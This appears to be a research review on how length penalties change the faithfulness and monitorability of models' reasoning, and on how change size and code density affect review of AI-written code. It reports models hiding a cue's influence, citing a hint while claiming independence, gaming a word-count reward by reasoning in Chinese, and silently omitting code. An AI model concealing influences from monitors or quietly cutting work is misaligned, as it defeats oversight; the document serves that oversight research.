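The reasoning itself became less informative after length training in cases where a small change in the question changed the model's answer. It was already misleading in these cases before length training: reading it made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate. In one example, Olmo3-7B set aside a patient's low genetic risk, called glucose the main factor and answered "no". For a patient who differed only in having medium genetic risk, it answered "yes". All three predictors that had read the reasoning expected "no", and all three that had not read it expected "yes". After length training, reading the reasoning lowered the predictors' accuracy by a further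 3 to 8 points in ten of the 15 settings.

### What a monitor can still detect

Monitorability declined less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues first tested sycophancy, the tendency to adjust an answer to what the user wants. They asked the models for help with a decision and included information that revealed the user's preferences. No trained model's monitorability score was more than 0.08 below that of its original version, although some reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest texts began by summarising the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views. A model can disclose this kind of influence in a single sentence, so short reasoning could still include it.

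The other test used 150 medical exam questions with an added sentence that favoured a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believe it. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Across all settings, the losses correlated more strongly with how far the reasoning had shrunk relative to the original model's (a correlation of 0.68) than with its length in tokens. For example, Olmo3-7B wrote more with the 512-token target than Qwen3-8B did after training with the fixed budget, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. No single length is therefore safe for every model, and an overseer can get a better warning by comparing a model's average length before and after training. The evidence for relative length is limited, because all three large losses came from the same method. On Qwen3-4B,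 tighter targets led to larger losses, but that comparison uses one trained model with three prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of training.

The cue's influence became harder to see in two ways. With the 512-token target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, compared with 6% before training. In one question, about a patient with muscle rigidity after surgery, the cue named the wrong drug. The original model gave the cue as its reason for choosing that drug, while the trained model made a clinical case for the same choice. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A doctor could still find the medical error in either kind of response, but would not learn that the cue had caused it.

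A model can also become easier to influence while its reasoning remains just as easy to monitor. A claim that doctors most often choose a certain option raised Olmo3-7B's rate of choosing that option by 25 percentage points before training and by 39 points after training by comparison. Sycophancy did not increase in this way.

The largest model in the study has 8 billion parameters. The researchers also wanted to test long tasks in which a model uses tools and may pursue a hidden objective, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably.

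### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a different reward, c × (1 − α × σ(z)). The term c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length. The term z is how many standard deviations a response's length is above the average for correct responses to the same problem, and the function σ converts z to a value between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, the correct responses of 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens in the earlier example would earn about 0.90, 0.83 and 0.68. On competition problems, a penalty with α = 0.1 shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by only 1%.

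A weak length penalty can accidentally become a strong one. Many training programs divide the differences between rewards by their standard deviation. If every response to a problem is correct, the rewards differ only in the length term, and the division scales that difference to the same size regardless of the penalty's weight, α. When Arora and Zanette included this step, responses shrank rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out.

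In early 2026, two researchers trained models with almost the same reward and used hints to measure the effect on faithfulness. They gave a model multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and looked only at cases where the hint had apparently made the model switch to the suggested answer. They report that Arora and Zanette had run a similar test by searching the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and had concluded that length penalties reduce faithfulness. The two researchers got similar figures when they ran this word search on the same trained models. They then asked an AI judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. Measured this way, faithfulness rose as the penalty became stronger.

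Both results can be true of the same responses. The numbers below are invented to show how, for 100 answers that switched to the hinted option:

| What the reasoning does | Mentions the hint | Depends on the hint | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the professor, then claims to work independently | Yes | No | 50 | 20 |
| Gives the professor's opinion as a reason | Yes | Yes | 20 | 35 |
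| Leaves out the professor | No | No | 30 | 45 |

The share that mentions the hint falls from 70% to 55%, while the share that depends on it rises from 20% to 35%. The second measure is better for an overseer who wants to know why the model chose its answer, because reasoning that cites the professor and then presents the answer as independent is misleading. But the first might be better for a monitor that only needs a reason to look closer.

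The researchers saw the same rise in two other models they trained themselves, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The more a model's answers to mathematics problems had shrunk, the more often its reasoning acknowledged depending on a hint. After the researchers adjusted for the change in response length, about 59% of the increase under the strongest penalty remained, and they could not explain this remainder.

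This hint test is closer to what Lewis-Lim and colleagues call monitorability than to their measure of faithfulness, since it measures whether the text reveals an influence. The findings still conflict, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B presented cues as mere confirmation more often when its reasoning was very short. The experiments used different rewards, cues and judges, any of which could explain the conflict. The hint test also has two weaknesses. Its results changed with the position of the hint in the prompt, and it counts an answer that switched by chance as unfaithful, whereas the monitorability score makes some allowance for chance.

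Two other studies of length penalties also disagree with each other, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues. In 2025, Matt MacDermott and others found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. Some of their models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese, probably because a simple word counter relies on spaces between words, which Chinese doesn't use. In 2026, Max Kaufmann and others predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this on toy tasks with a penalty for exceeding a fixed length. Each study tested only one penalty.

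### Shortcuts in the work itself

Training for brevity can also change how a model does a task. The two researchers who ran the hint test gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model checked the text word by word and answered correctly in 94% of attempts. After training with the length penalty, it answered correctly in 84%. In half of the wrong answers, it had reviewed the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. Each version made 100 attempts, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, though it comes from a single text. The trained model went back to checking word by word when it was told to think step by step.

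An auditor could have noticed this shortcut because the model announced its paragraph-by-paragraph plan at the start of its reasoning. The researchers also asked the model to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. On two of these tasks, the trained model often stopped partway through and omitted later functions that needed no changes. An AI judge could not detect this second shortcut from the reasoning, where the model never mentioned its decision to leave the functions out. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function did need a change, the model's performance recovered fully. The omissions were easy to find by comparing the old code with the new, so here an auditor would have learned more from the output than from the reasoning.

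### Why longer reasoning can be easier to monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) appears to support longer reasoning, as it found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A monitor also did much better when it could see the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and answers. The paper introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. Some add a cue and test whether a monitor can detect its influence. Others test whether a monitor can identify the steps a model took, or predict from its reasoning whether it cheated.

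OpenAI varied reasoning effort, a setting that makes the same trained model write more or less, so these results don't show what a length penalty would do. At low effort, a model may stop before it has mentioned a hint. Training with a length penalty changes the model itself, which could learn to mention the hint in fewer words or to leave it out even when there is room for it.

In tests with hints, Anthropic found that a model's unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than its faithful ones. Faithfulness tended to be lower on harder questions, which usually take more reasoning, so difficulty may explain both the length and the unfaithfulness. Shortening the unfaithful responses would not necessarily make them faithful.

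To measure an effect of training, researchers have to change the length allowed during training and keep the rest the same. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, did this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, training it on the same mathematics problems with three different limits on response length. The table gives its monitorability on four kinds of test question:

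| Limit in training (tokens) | Average | Mathematics | Code | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 6,144 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 8,192 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The longest limit produced a slightly more capable model that was harder to monitor. Xiong and colleagues suggest that room for long responses encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning. Their result comes from one small model, but it fits Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that a fixed budget harmed faithfulness less than most other settings.

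| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| One model at different effort settings (OpenAI) | Longer reasoning was easier to monitor |
| Different responses from one model (Anthropic) | Unfaithful reasoning was longer |
| One model trained with different limits (Xiong and colleagues) | Longer limits made reasoning harder to monitor |
| Models before and after length training (Lewis-Lim and colleagues) | Little change in monitorability, except under heavy compression |

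Xiong and colleagues also found that models whose responses varied less were usually easier to monitor. On medical questions, the correlation between the smaller model's monitorability and the randomness of its responses was about −0.82. This resembles the link between consistency and faithfulness, but neither correlation shows which change causes the other.

Xiong and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. More monitorable models attended more to the question, both while reasoning and while answering, but they tended to attend less to their reasoning while answering. Xiong and colleagues warn that such a model could get a high monitorability score by following the question closely, even if its reasoning is a plausible story that didn't cause its answer.

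OpenAI's results suggest one way to improve monitorability without changing the reward. A developer who would otherwise run a large model at low effort can run a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model can come close to the same capability and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

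The other way is to ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The reasoning the model wrote before answering these questions revealed more than its answers did. An overseer could therefore accept short reasoning in most cases and ask for more text only when something looks suspicious.

### Which extra text matters

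A reward based on accuracy and length will tend to remove text that doesn't help the model reach correct answers. To find out which text that is, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* sampled many responses to the same questions from 25 models. It paired shorter responses with ones at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan, so the responses in each pair differed mainly in length.

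Without this pairing, longer responses look worse because models tend to write more when they are struggling. In Qwen3-4B's unpaired responses, length and accuracy correlated at −0.25. With the plan held fixed, the extra length made almost no difference for most reasoning models. On competition mathematics, the longer responses of 13 models were half a percentage point less accurate. One family of DeepSeek models gained 1.9 points, and some models without reasoning training gained more on grade-school problems.

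The researchers then labelled the extra text without knowing which responses were correct. Checks, such as substituting an answer back into the equation, distinguished the longer responses that did better from those that did worse, but elaboration and restatement did not. A penalty that removes restatements should therefore do little to lower the model's accuracy, while one that removes checks may lower it more.

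Text that can be cut without reducing accuracy may still help an auditor. In OpenAI's example from the prover-verifier game, the solution about Shawna's father became easier to check when it repeated each fact before using it. A length penalty that accounts only for accuracy doesn't reward the model for keeping such repetition, but a reward for transfer utility might.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

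Every length reward described here counts a response as correct if its final answer is right, whatever the steps. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often a right answer comes with wrong steps. They trained small language models on artificial word problems. A program knows which quantities each step of a solution needs, so it can check every line. The training examples contained only valid solutions with no unnecessary steps, and none needed more than 15 operations. The researchers then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each of several levels, some beyond that range:

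| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid reasoning | Invalid reasoning that passes the format and arithmetic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 200 |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 384 |

Nearly all the errors in the last column come from a step that uses the wrong quantity. In one of the paper's examples, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, the solution must add the number of glands to the number of another kind of organ. A solution that uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the same total, because both are 21. An auditor who only redoes the arithmetic will miss this error. To find it, the auditor has to compare each line with the question, as with the deceptive solution that multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3.

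Reasoning can also help a model without being readable. Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on solutions with the tokens in the first part randomly shuffled. With about the first 10% of sentences shuffled, the model was as accurate as the original even on the hardest problems, although none of its solutions passed the check. With 30% shuffled, it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote only answers. The benefit disappeared when the solutions in training belonged to entirely different problems.

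These models have only 124 million parameters, and the study doesn't measure whether the written steps caused the answers. But it shows that reasoning can become unreliable on unfamiliar problems even when there is no length penalty and the model has no reason to deceive. An overseer who has checked a model's reasoning on easy problems should therefore test it again on hard ones.

Earlier researchers had taken the lack of unnecessary steps in such models' solutions as a sign that the models work out which steps a question needs. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training a model on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. Only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When they kept the text of some problems but asked the original model about a different quantity, it more often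 included steps that only the old question had required. The original model had partly learned to be concise by imitating its examples, so a solution with no unnecessary steps is weak evidence that the model worked out which steps were needed.

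## Code review: the size of a change and the density of the code

When a model writes software, an overseer can examine the code as well as the reasoning behind it. Software teams have long checked human programmers' work through code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before the team adds it to the program.

A change can be short because it is small, with few lines to read, or because its code is compact, with a lot happening on each line. Rewriting ten plain lines as three dense ones leaves the reviewer less to read but more to work out on each line.

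### What a reviewer needs to know

Reviewers usually work from a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds and removes. For example, a change might make a function return nothing, instead of an empty list, when a customer has no orders. The new lines may look fine, but if billing code in another file counts the items on that list, it will crash for every customer without orders. The reviewer can find this defect only by knowing about the billing code or searching for it, however short the diff is.

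This is a functional defect, because the program does the wrong thing. Other defects, such as a misleading name or a duplicated block, make code harder to understand or change, and a reviewer can often see them in the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites research in which most of the defects found in industrial and student reviews were of this second kind. It also cites a Microsoft study in which reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change.

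At Meta, reviewers' comments were more often about function. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) classified 2,000 comments by human reviewers and found that 44.4% concerned correctness and reliability, 19.2% maintainability and 19.1% security. The sample contains only comments that led the author to change the code, which may partly explain the difference. None of these figures measures what the reviewers missed.

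### Whether reviewers miss more in large changes

The best-known evidence on size comes from a 2006 study in which SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, examined a programming team at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when they had more lines to read, and SmartBear advises reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time.

SmartBear had a commercial interest in the subject, and defects per thousand lines is not a catch rate. The invented figures below show how one can fall while the other stays the same:

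| Change | Lines | Defects present | Defects found | Found per 1,000 lines | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Large | 1,000 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Large and small changes can easily differ in how many defects they contain per line. A large change may include hundreds of lines that only rename a variable and have few defects to find. Large changes can also be harder, because they affect more of the program or come from more ambitious work. Without knowing how many defects each change contained, nobody can tell whether the reviewers became less careful or had fewer defects to find.

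Other studies agree with SmartBear's but have a similar problem. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which reviewers did significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones. Length and complexity increased together, so either could be the cause. According to Farrag, another study found that a smaller share of review comments was useful when a change affected more files.

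The size of a change could matter because of how people read code. In eye-tracking experiments that di Biase and colleagues describe, reviewers tended to read all the code once before studying individual lines. Those who spent too little time on this first reading took longer to find the defects. A larger change makes the first reading longer, and a hurried reviewer may cut it short.

Review also misses many bugs. In *Investigating code review quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) studied a year of changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They used an algorithm to trace the code corrected in later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. By this method, 54% of the reviewed changes had introduced bugs.

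That figure leaves out the bugs reviewers caught, which never entered the program, so it doesn't mean that reviewers caught 46% of bugs. The algorithm can also trace a bug to the wrong change. The figure covers changes of all sizes, so it doesn't by itself show that large ones are worse. Kononenko and colleagues also found that review quality was associated with reviewers' workload and experience, so a comparison of large and small changes would have to account for both.

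More effort may catch more errors. Michael Fagan reported in 1976 that formal inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). Small teams with a trained moderator met in person for these inspections and worked through checklists. Most modern reviewers read alone and much less formally. Fagan counted errors and the Mozilla study counted flawed changes, so their percentages are not comparable.

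### Splitting a mixed change

An experiment can separate size from difficulty by giving everyone the same code and varying only how it is divided. Di Biase and colleagues did this with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The program was a version of Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines of code. Participants first added three small features to learn how it worked.

The participants then reviewed two changes. One gave an enemy a new way of choosing its moves, and the other reorganised a function that all the enemies used. Half received both changes in a single pull request, and the other half received them in two separate pull requests. There was no time limit.

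Participants who reviewed the changes separately raised fewer false alarms, but they didn't find more defects or understand the purpose of the changes any better. They also looked up more of the surrounding code, which may have helped them dismiss unfounded suspicions. The AI grader that checked competition proofs in modules showed a similar pattern.

With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the number of defects found. It also tested only a split into two parts and kept the total amount of code the same, so it doesn't show what would happen if reviewers had less code to read overall, or if a change of several thousand lines were divided into twenty parts. In an earlier study cited by di Biase and colleagues, students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated, and took about as long.

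Splitting a change can also hide a defect that depends on both parts. Suppose one pull request changes a function to return kilometres instead of miles, while another adds a call to the function that expects miles. Each is correct without the other, but together they give wrong distances. Two reviewers who each read only one part could each approve the part they read. Separate review works best when the parts are independent or when someone also checks how they fit together.

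### Compact code that programmers misread

Very small patterns in code can mislead a reader. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, call them atoms of confusion. In the programming language C, for example, a programmer can use "or" to decide whether an instruction runs:

```
int a = 1;
int b = 5;
a || b++;
printf("%d %d", a, b);
```

A longer version does the same thing:

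```
int a = 1;
int b = 5;
if (a == 0) {
    b = b + 1;
}
printf("%d %d", a, b);
```

Both programs print "1 5". To see why the first one does, a reader needs to know three rules:

- The symbol `||` means "or", and C counts any number except 0 as true.
- C evaluates the left side first and ignores the right side if the left is already true.
- The instruction `b++` adds 1 to b.

Since a is 1, the left side is true and C never evaluates `b++`. A reader who forgets the second rule will expect "1 6". The longer version makes the condition explicit, so if the programmer had meant to increase b when a is *not* 0, a reviewer could see the mistake in the line `if (a == 0)`. In the compact version, the reviewer would first have to work out the condition.

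Gopstein and colleagues took patterns like this from code known to be confusing. They asked 73 participants to work out by hand what short programs would do. Some programs contained a pattern, and others did the same thing in plainer code. The participants made significantly more mistakes when the patterns were present.

*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Aniche, 2021) repeated the experiment in another language with 132 computer science students. For 7 of the 14 patterns tested, the students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make a mistake than with the plainer version. The other seven had no such clear effect, so a reviewer cannot assume compact code is always harder to read. The students were beginners, and experienced programmers may know the rules better.

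The patterns are common in real software. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) counted occurrences of 15 kinds in 14 popular C and C++ projects, including the core of the Linux operating system, and found an average of one every 23 lines. At that rate, a 400-line change would contain about 17. The patterns were also strongly correlated with bug fixes, but this doesn't prove that they caused the bugs, because difficult parts of a program may lead to both compact code and mistakes.

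These experiments all measured whether people understood what the code does. To find a functional defect, an auditor must also know what the code should do.

### A long repetitive function and a short one

Jbara and Feitelson (2014), in *On the Effect of Code Regularity on Comprehension*, tested whether repetition makes long code easier to read than its length suggests. They wrote three versions of a function that finds the most frequent digits in a number, such as 2 in 1,223.

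The longest version has a separate block of code for each digit from 0 to 9. Simplified, its counting part looks like this:

```
case 0: count0 = count0 + 1; break;
case 1: count1 = count1 + 1; break;
case 2: count2 = count2 + 1; break;
```

Seven more lines follow the same pattern. The shortest version keeps the ten counts in a numbered list, called an array, and one line replaces all ten cases:

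```
count[digit] = count[digit] + 1;
```

The third version sorts the digits and then processes them with a complicated condition.

Sixty-four students each received one version. They explained what it did, then tried to find and fix eight bugs that the researchers had added, and finally extended the function. They had no time limit and did not know how many bugs there were. All scores in the table are out of 100, and the score for bugs is the percentage of the eight that the students dealt with.

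| Version | Lines | Explaining | Bugs | Minutes spent on bugs | Extending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks | 125 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 8.9 | 57.2 |
| Array | 29 | 69.5 | 35.9 | 8.1 | 40.5 |
| Sorting | 48 | 52.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 18.9 |

The students dealt with about three of the eight bugs in both the longest version (125 lines) and the shortest (29 lines), and took a similar amount of time on each. In the sorting version (48 lines), they dealt with fewer than one on average. The longest version was therefore as easy to audit as the shortest, and much easier than the sorting version.

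The longest version is like a case analysis that treats every digit the same way, so a reader who has understood one block can read the next much faster. Over all three tasks, the students spent about 15 seconds per line on this version and 57 on the array version. The array version replaces the cases with a stronger idea, which most of the students probably already knew because arrays are a standard technique.

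The second experiment used two image-processing functions, and the shorter code did worse. The short versions first add a border around the image, so that edge pixels have neighbours on every side, and then process everything in a few dense lines. The long versions keep the original image and repeat similar code to check for each edge. The short and long versions were 34 and 53 lines for one function, and 26 and 46 for the other.

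Jbara and Feitelson asked 39 students to explain one function in its long form and the other in its short form:

| Order | Long, repetitive version | Short, dense version |
|---|---|---|
| Students read it first | 80.6 | 47.8 |
| Students read it second | 64.2 | 53.9 |

The times again did not differ significantly. Students may not have recognised the purpose of the border as easily as that of an array of counts. If so, the two experiments together suggest that a stronger idea saves the reader effort only if the reader already knows it or can quickly understand it.

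Students' difficulty ratings poorly predicted how well they understood the code. Those who rated the repetitive functions hard scored 70.4, not far below the 76.1 scored by those who rated them easy or moderate. Most of the students who found them hard complained about the number of conditions and loops.

Experienced programmers also seem to judge the complexity of code more by its repetition than by its length. In earlier research by the same group, developers rated the complexity of 30 functions from Linux. To measure repetition, the researchers stripped each function down to its control structure and tested how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. The more a function shrank, the less complex developers found it (a correlation of −0.585). The number of lines correlated only weakly with their ratings (0.16).

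These experiments used only three small programming problems, and most of the students were taking courses taught by Jbara and Feitelson. The versions differ in method as well as length, so the sorting version may have done badly because its method is awkward. In repetitive code, a reader who skims the later blocks because they look the same may miss a slip in one of them, and the overall scores don't show how often that happened. Jbara and Feitelson also warn that someone who later changes the function has to change every block and may forget one.

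### Short names and full names

Programmers choose names for the quantities in their code, and short names make code more compact without changing what it does. The following lines could both come from a function that checks a login:

```
return password == user;
return a == b;
```

Both lines contain the same mistake. The function should compare the typed password with the stored password, but it uses the user's name instead of the stored password. The names in the first line make the mistake visible, while a reader of the second has to remember what a and b stand for.

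Three researchers tested the effect of names in code in an online experiment with 72 professional C# programmers. Each programmer looked for one defect in each of six 15-line functions. Three functions had a functional defect, and three had a syntax error such as a missing bracket. The names were full words, abbreviations such as "rqs" for "request", or unrelated single letters. Comments at the top explained what the shorter names meant, but participants could see only seven lines at a time.

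Participants found functional defects about 19% faster when names were full words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. Abbreviations were no better than single letters. With single letters, participants went back to the comments more often. The type of name made no difference to how fast they found syntax errors, which they could recognise without understanding the code. Full names therefore helped because the reader had less to look up, as with the repeated facts in the solution about Shawna's father.

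The researchers excluded anyone who failed to find a defect after three attempts, so the experiment measured speed rather than the catch rate. Faster reading would let a reviewer with limited time check more code, but it may not reveal defects that the reviewer would otherwise miss.

*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports a similar result for 88 Java developers, who found functional defects about 14% faster when names were longer and more descriptive. Again, there was no such effect for syntax errors. But Scanniello (2017) had people fix faults in code with either abbreviated or full-word names, and found no evidence that full words helped. Fixing a fault involves more work than finding it, so a modest gain in reading speed could be hard to detect in the overall result.

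### Larger AI-written changes and shallower reviews

Programmers who work with AI report that the changes they review have grown. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). For each problem, the table shows what share of respondents had it in at least half of cases, and how many thought it had become more or less common since programmers began writing code with AI.

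| Problem | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to be faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

These are opinions, and only 9% of the developers invited took part. The survey doesn't show whether the large changes were the ones that received shallow reviews. The last row matters for auditing because a human author can normally explain why a line is there. Some interviewees said authors now passed questions on to the AI, or admitted they had left its code unchanged.

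Of those surveyed, 71% said their reviews now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This may be a good use of their time if other checks find the detailed errors, but it may also be a way to cope with more code than anyone can read closely. Newman and colleagues found evidence of both in the interviews.

Public data on AI-written changes are less clear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about how large these changes are and whether projects accept them more or less readily than human-written ones. Farrag cites several studies in which projects accepted large AI-written changes less often than small ones. But many rejected changes were duplicates or had been abandoned, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer found a defect.

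Agarwal and colleagues analysed pull requests on GitHub. Projects accepted those written by AI agents several times faster than those written by humans, with less discussion per line. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to near the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%.

For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes receive more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, because the developer asked for the change but may not have read the code before reviewing it.

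### Knowledge from outside the change

One developer in Newman and colleagues' study described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but damaged the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed the damage only after accepting the fix. Interviewees said that such changes often pass the automated tests, and that only someone who knows the product can see the harm they do elsewhere. In the debate about a pull request, the deciding fact (which version of a library the production system ran) was also outside the change.

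Farrag measured how often reviewers of AI-written changes refer to code outside the change. A program searched each project's existing code for names that appeared in its review comments, covering 92,042 comments from 2,034 projects. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something outside the change, such as an existing function that the author could use. The program misses many references, so the real share is probably higher.

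Reviewers named outside code more often in larger projects. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. If 5% of comments named outside code in a project with 100 files, about 6.6% would in a project with 1,000. Most of the increase was among projects with up to about 3,000 files, and the results for larger projects were imprecise.

Changes written by people showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two. Outside knowledge therefore seems to matter for code review in general, and the study gives little reason to think that reviewing AI-written code requires much more of it. But the comments show only what reviewers knew. A reviewer who has never heard of the billing code in the earlier example will not mention it, so a defect missed for that reason will not appear in this kind of data.

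This limits how much a smaller change can help an overseer. A ten-line change in a large program may require reading hundreds of lines elsewhere. A common example is code that duplicates something the project already has. The duplicate may be correct and easy to read, but the diff doesn't show that it is unnecessary. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 27% of respondents said they met such duplicates at least half the time.

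### Tools that choose what to read

AI can also review code, but its comments often concern the less important problems. Maddila and colleagues compared 2,000 comments by Meta's existing AI reviewer with those by people:

| Subject of comment | People | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% |
| Maintainability | 19.2% | 22.9% |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% |
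| Performance | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Design | 3.6% | 16.2% |

The comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers, because the AI sample also includes comments that authors did not act on. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help reported more minor issues but no more serious defects. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it for reviewing didn't find it easier to keep up with the number of changes.

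Meta therefore built Spotlight, a tool meant to show reviewers where to look. One call to a language model proposes parts of the change that may need attention. A second call discards proposals that are wrong, trivial or impossible to act on. Spotlight then ranks the rest by severity and shows the reviewer the top few.

Maddila and colleagues tested it on 298 AI-assisted changes. In 208 of them, a human reviewer had found a real issue. The results for those 208 were:

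| Measure | Existing AI reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the change needed a comment | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Had a real defect's location among its first five findings | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of known issues found | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Share of findings that matched a known issue | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Time to first result | 336 seconds | 55 seconds |

Spotlight was about three times as good as the older tool at finding the right place and used a fifth of the tokens. But it pointed to a real defect in only about 20 of the 208 changes, so a reviewer who read only its five suggestions would usually look in the wrong place. The test excluded issues that no one could recognise from the diff alone, including functional defects that depend on outside knowledge. Some findings that matched no known issue may have been real defects that the human reviewers had missed.

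Spotlight's higher rate in the first row came with more false alarms. Across all 298 changes, including 90 without a known issue, Spotlight correctly commented or stayed silent on 59.4%, and the older tool on 45.4%. If these figures are simple averages, Spotlight stayed silent on about 62% of the 90 clean changes and the older tool on about 95%. Averaging the rate of comments on flawed changes with the rate of silence on clean ones then gives about 60% for both tools. Spotlight may mostly have commented more often, rather than been better at telling flawed changes from sound ones. Its advantage in locating defects is stronger evidence that it directs attention better.

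Another part of the system checks whether an AI did what the developer wanted. One model works out the developer's goals from the conversation with the coding agent. A second model, which doesn't see that conversation, describes the finished code as a short list of tasks. A third compares the two and gives a score from 0 (the code matches the request) to 100 (it does something else). The comparison can reveal that the code solves the wrong problem, just as reading a theorem's statement before trusting its Lean proof can reveal that the proof is of the wrong theorem.

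The system and a human judge each sorted 118 changes into five categories and agreed 64.4% of the time. Most of the system's errors were off by one category. The short list helps only if it is accurate, because a reader who relies on it won't see what it omits. Developers who saw the score improved it by an additional 5.76 points when they revised their code, but they had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful anyway.

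In spring 2026, Meta began letting some authors approve their own changes without waiting for another person's review if the system found no serious problems. By the time of the report, Maddila and colleagues had traced no defects to these changes, but programmers had reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early version. Only 78 authors a week were completing the process, so a few reversals could account for the difference. But the system had already filtered out changes that looked risky, so if the filter worked well, the remaining changes should have been reversed less often than ordinary ones.

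## How the length of an AI explanation affects human readers

People who ask an AI a question often have only its explanation to judge the answer by, with no code to run or formal proof to check. A longer explanation can make them trust the answer more, and it can also help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The two effects are easy to confuse because either can raise the share of right answers that readers accept.

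Suppose readers who see only an AI's answers accept 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. These invented figures show what a longer explanation might change:

| Effect of the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| More trust only | 75% | 65% |
| Better discrimination only | 70% | 40% |

If readers only become more trusting, the share of wrong answers they catch falls from 50% to 35%, whereas it rises to 60% if they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An experiment that measures only how often readers accept right answers would show an improvement in both cases.

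### Longer explanations and confidence

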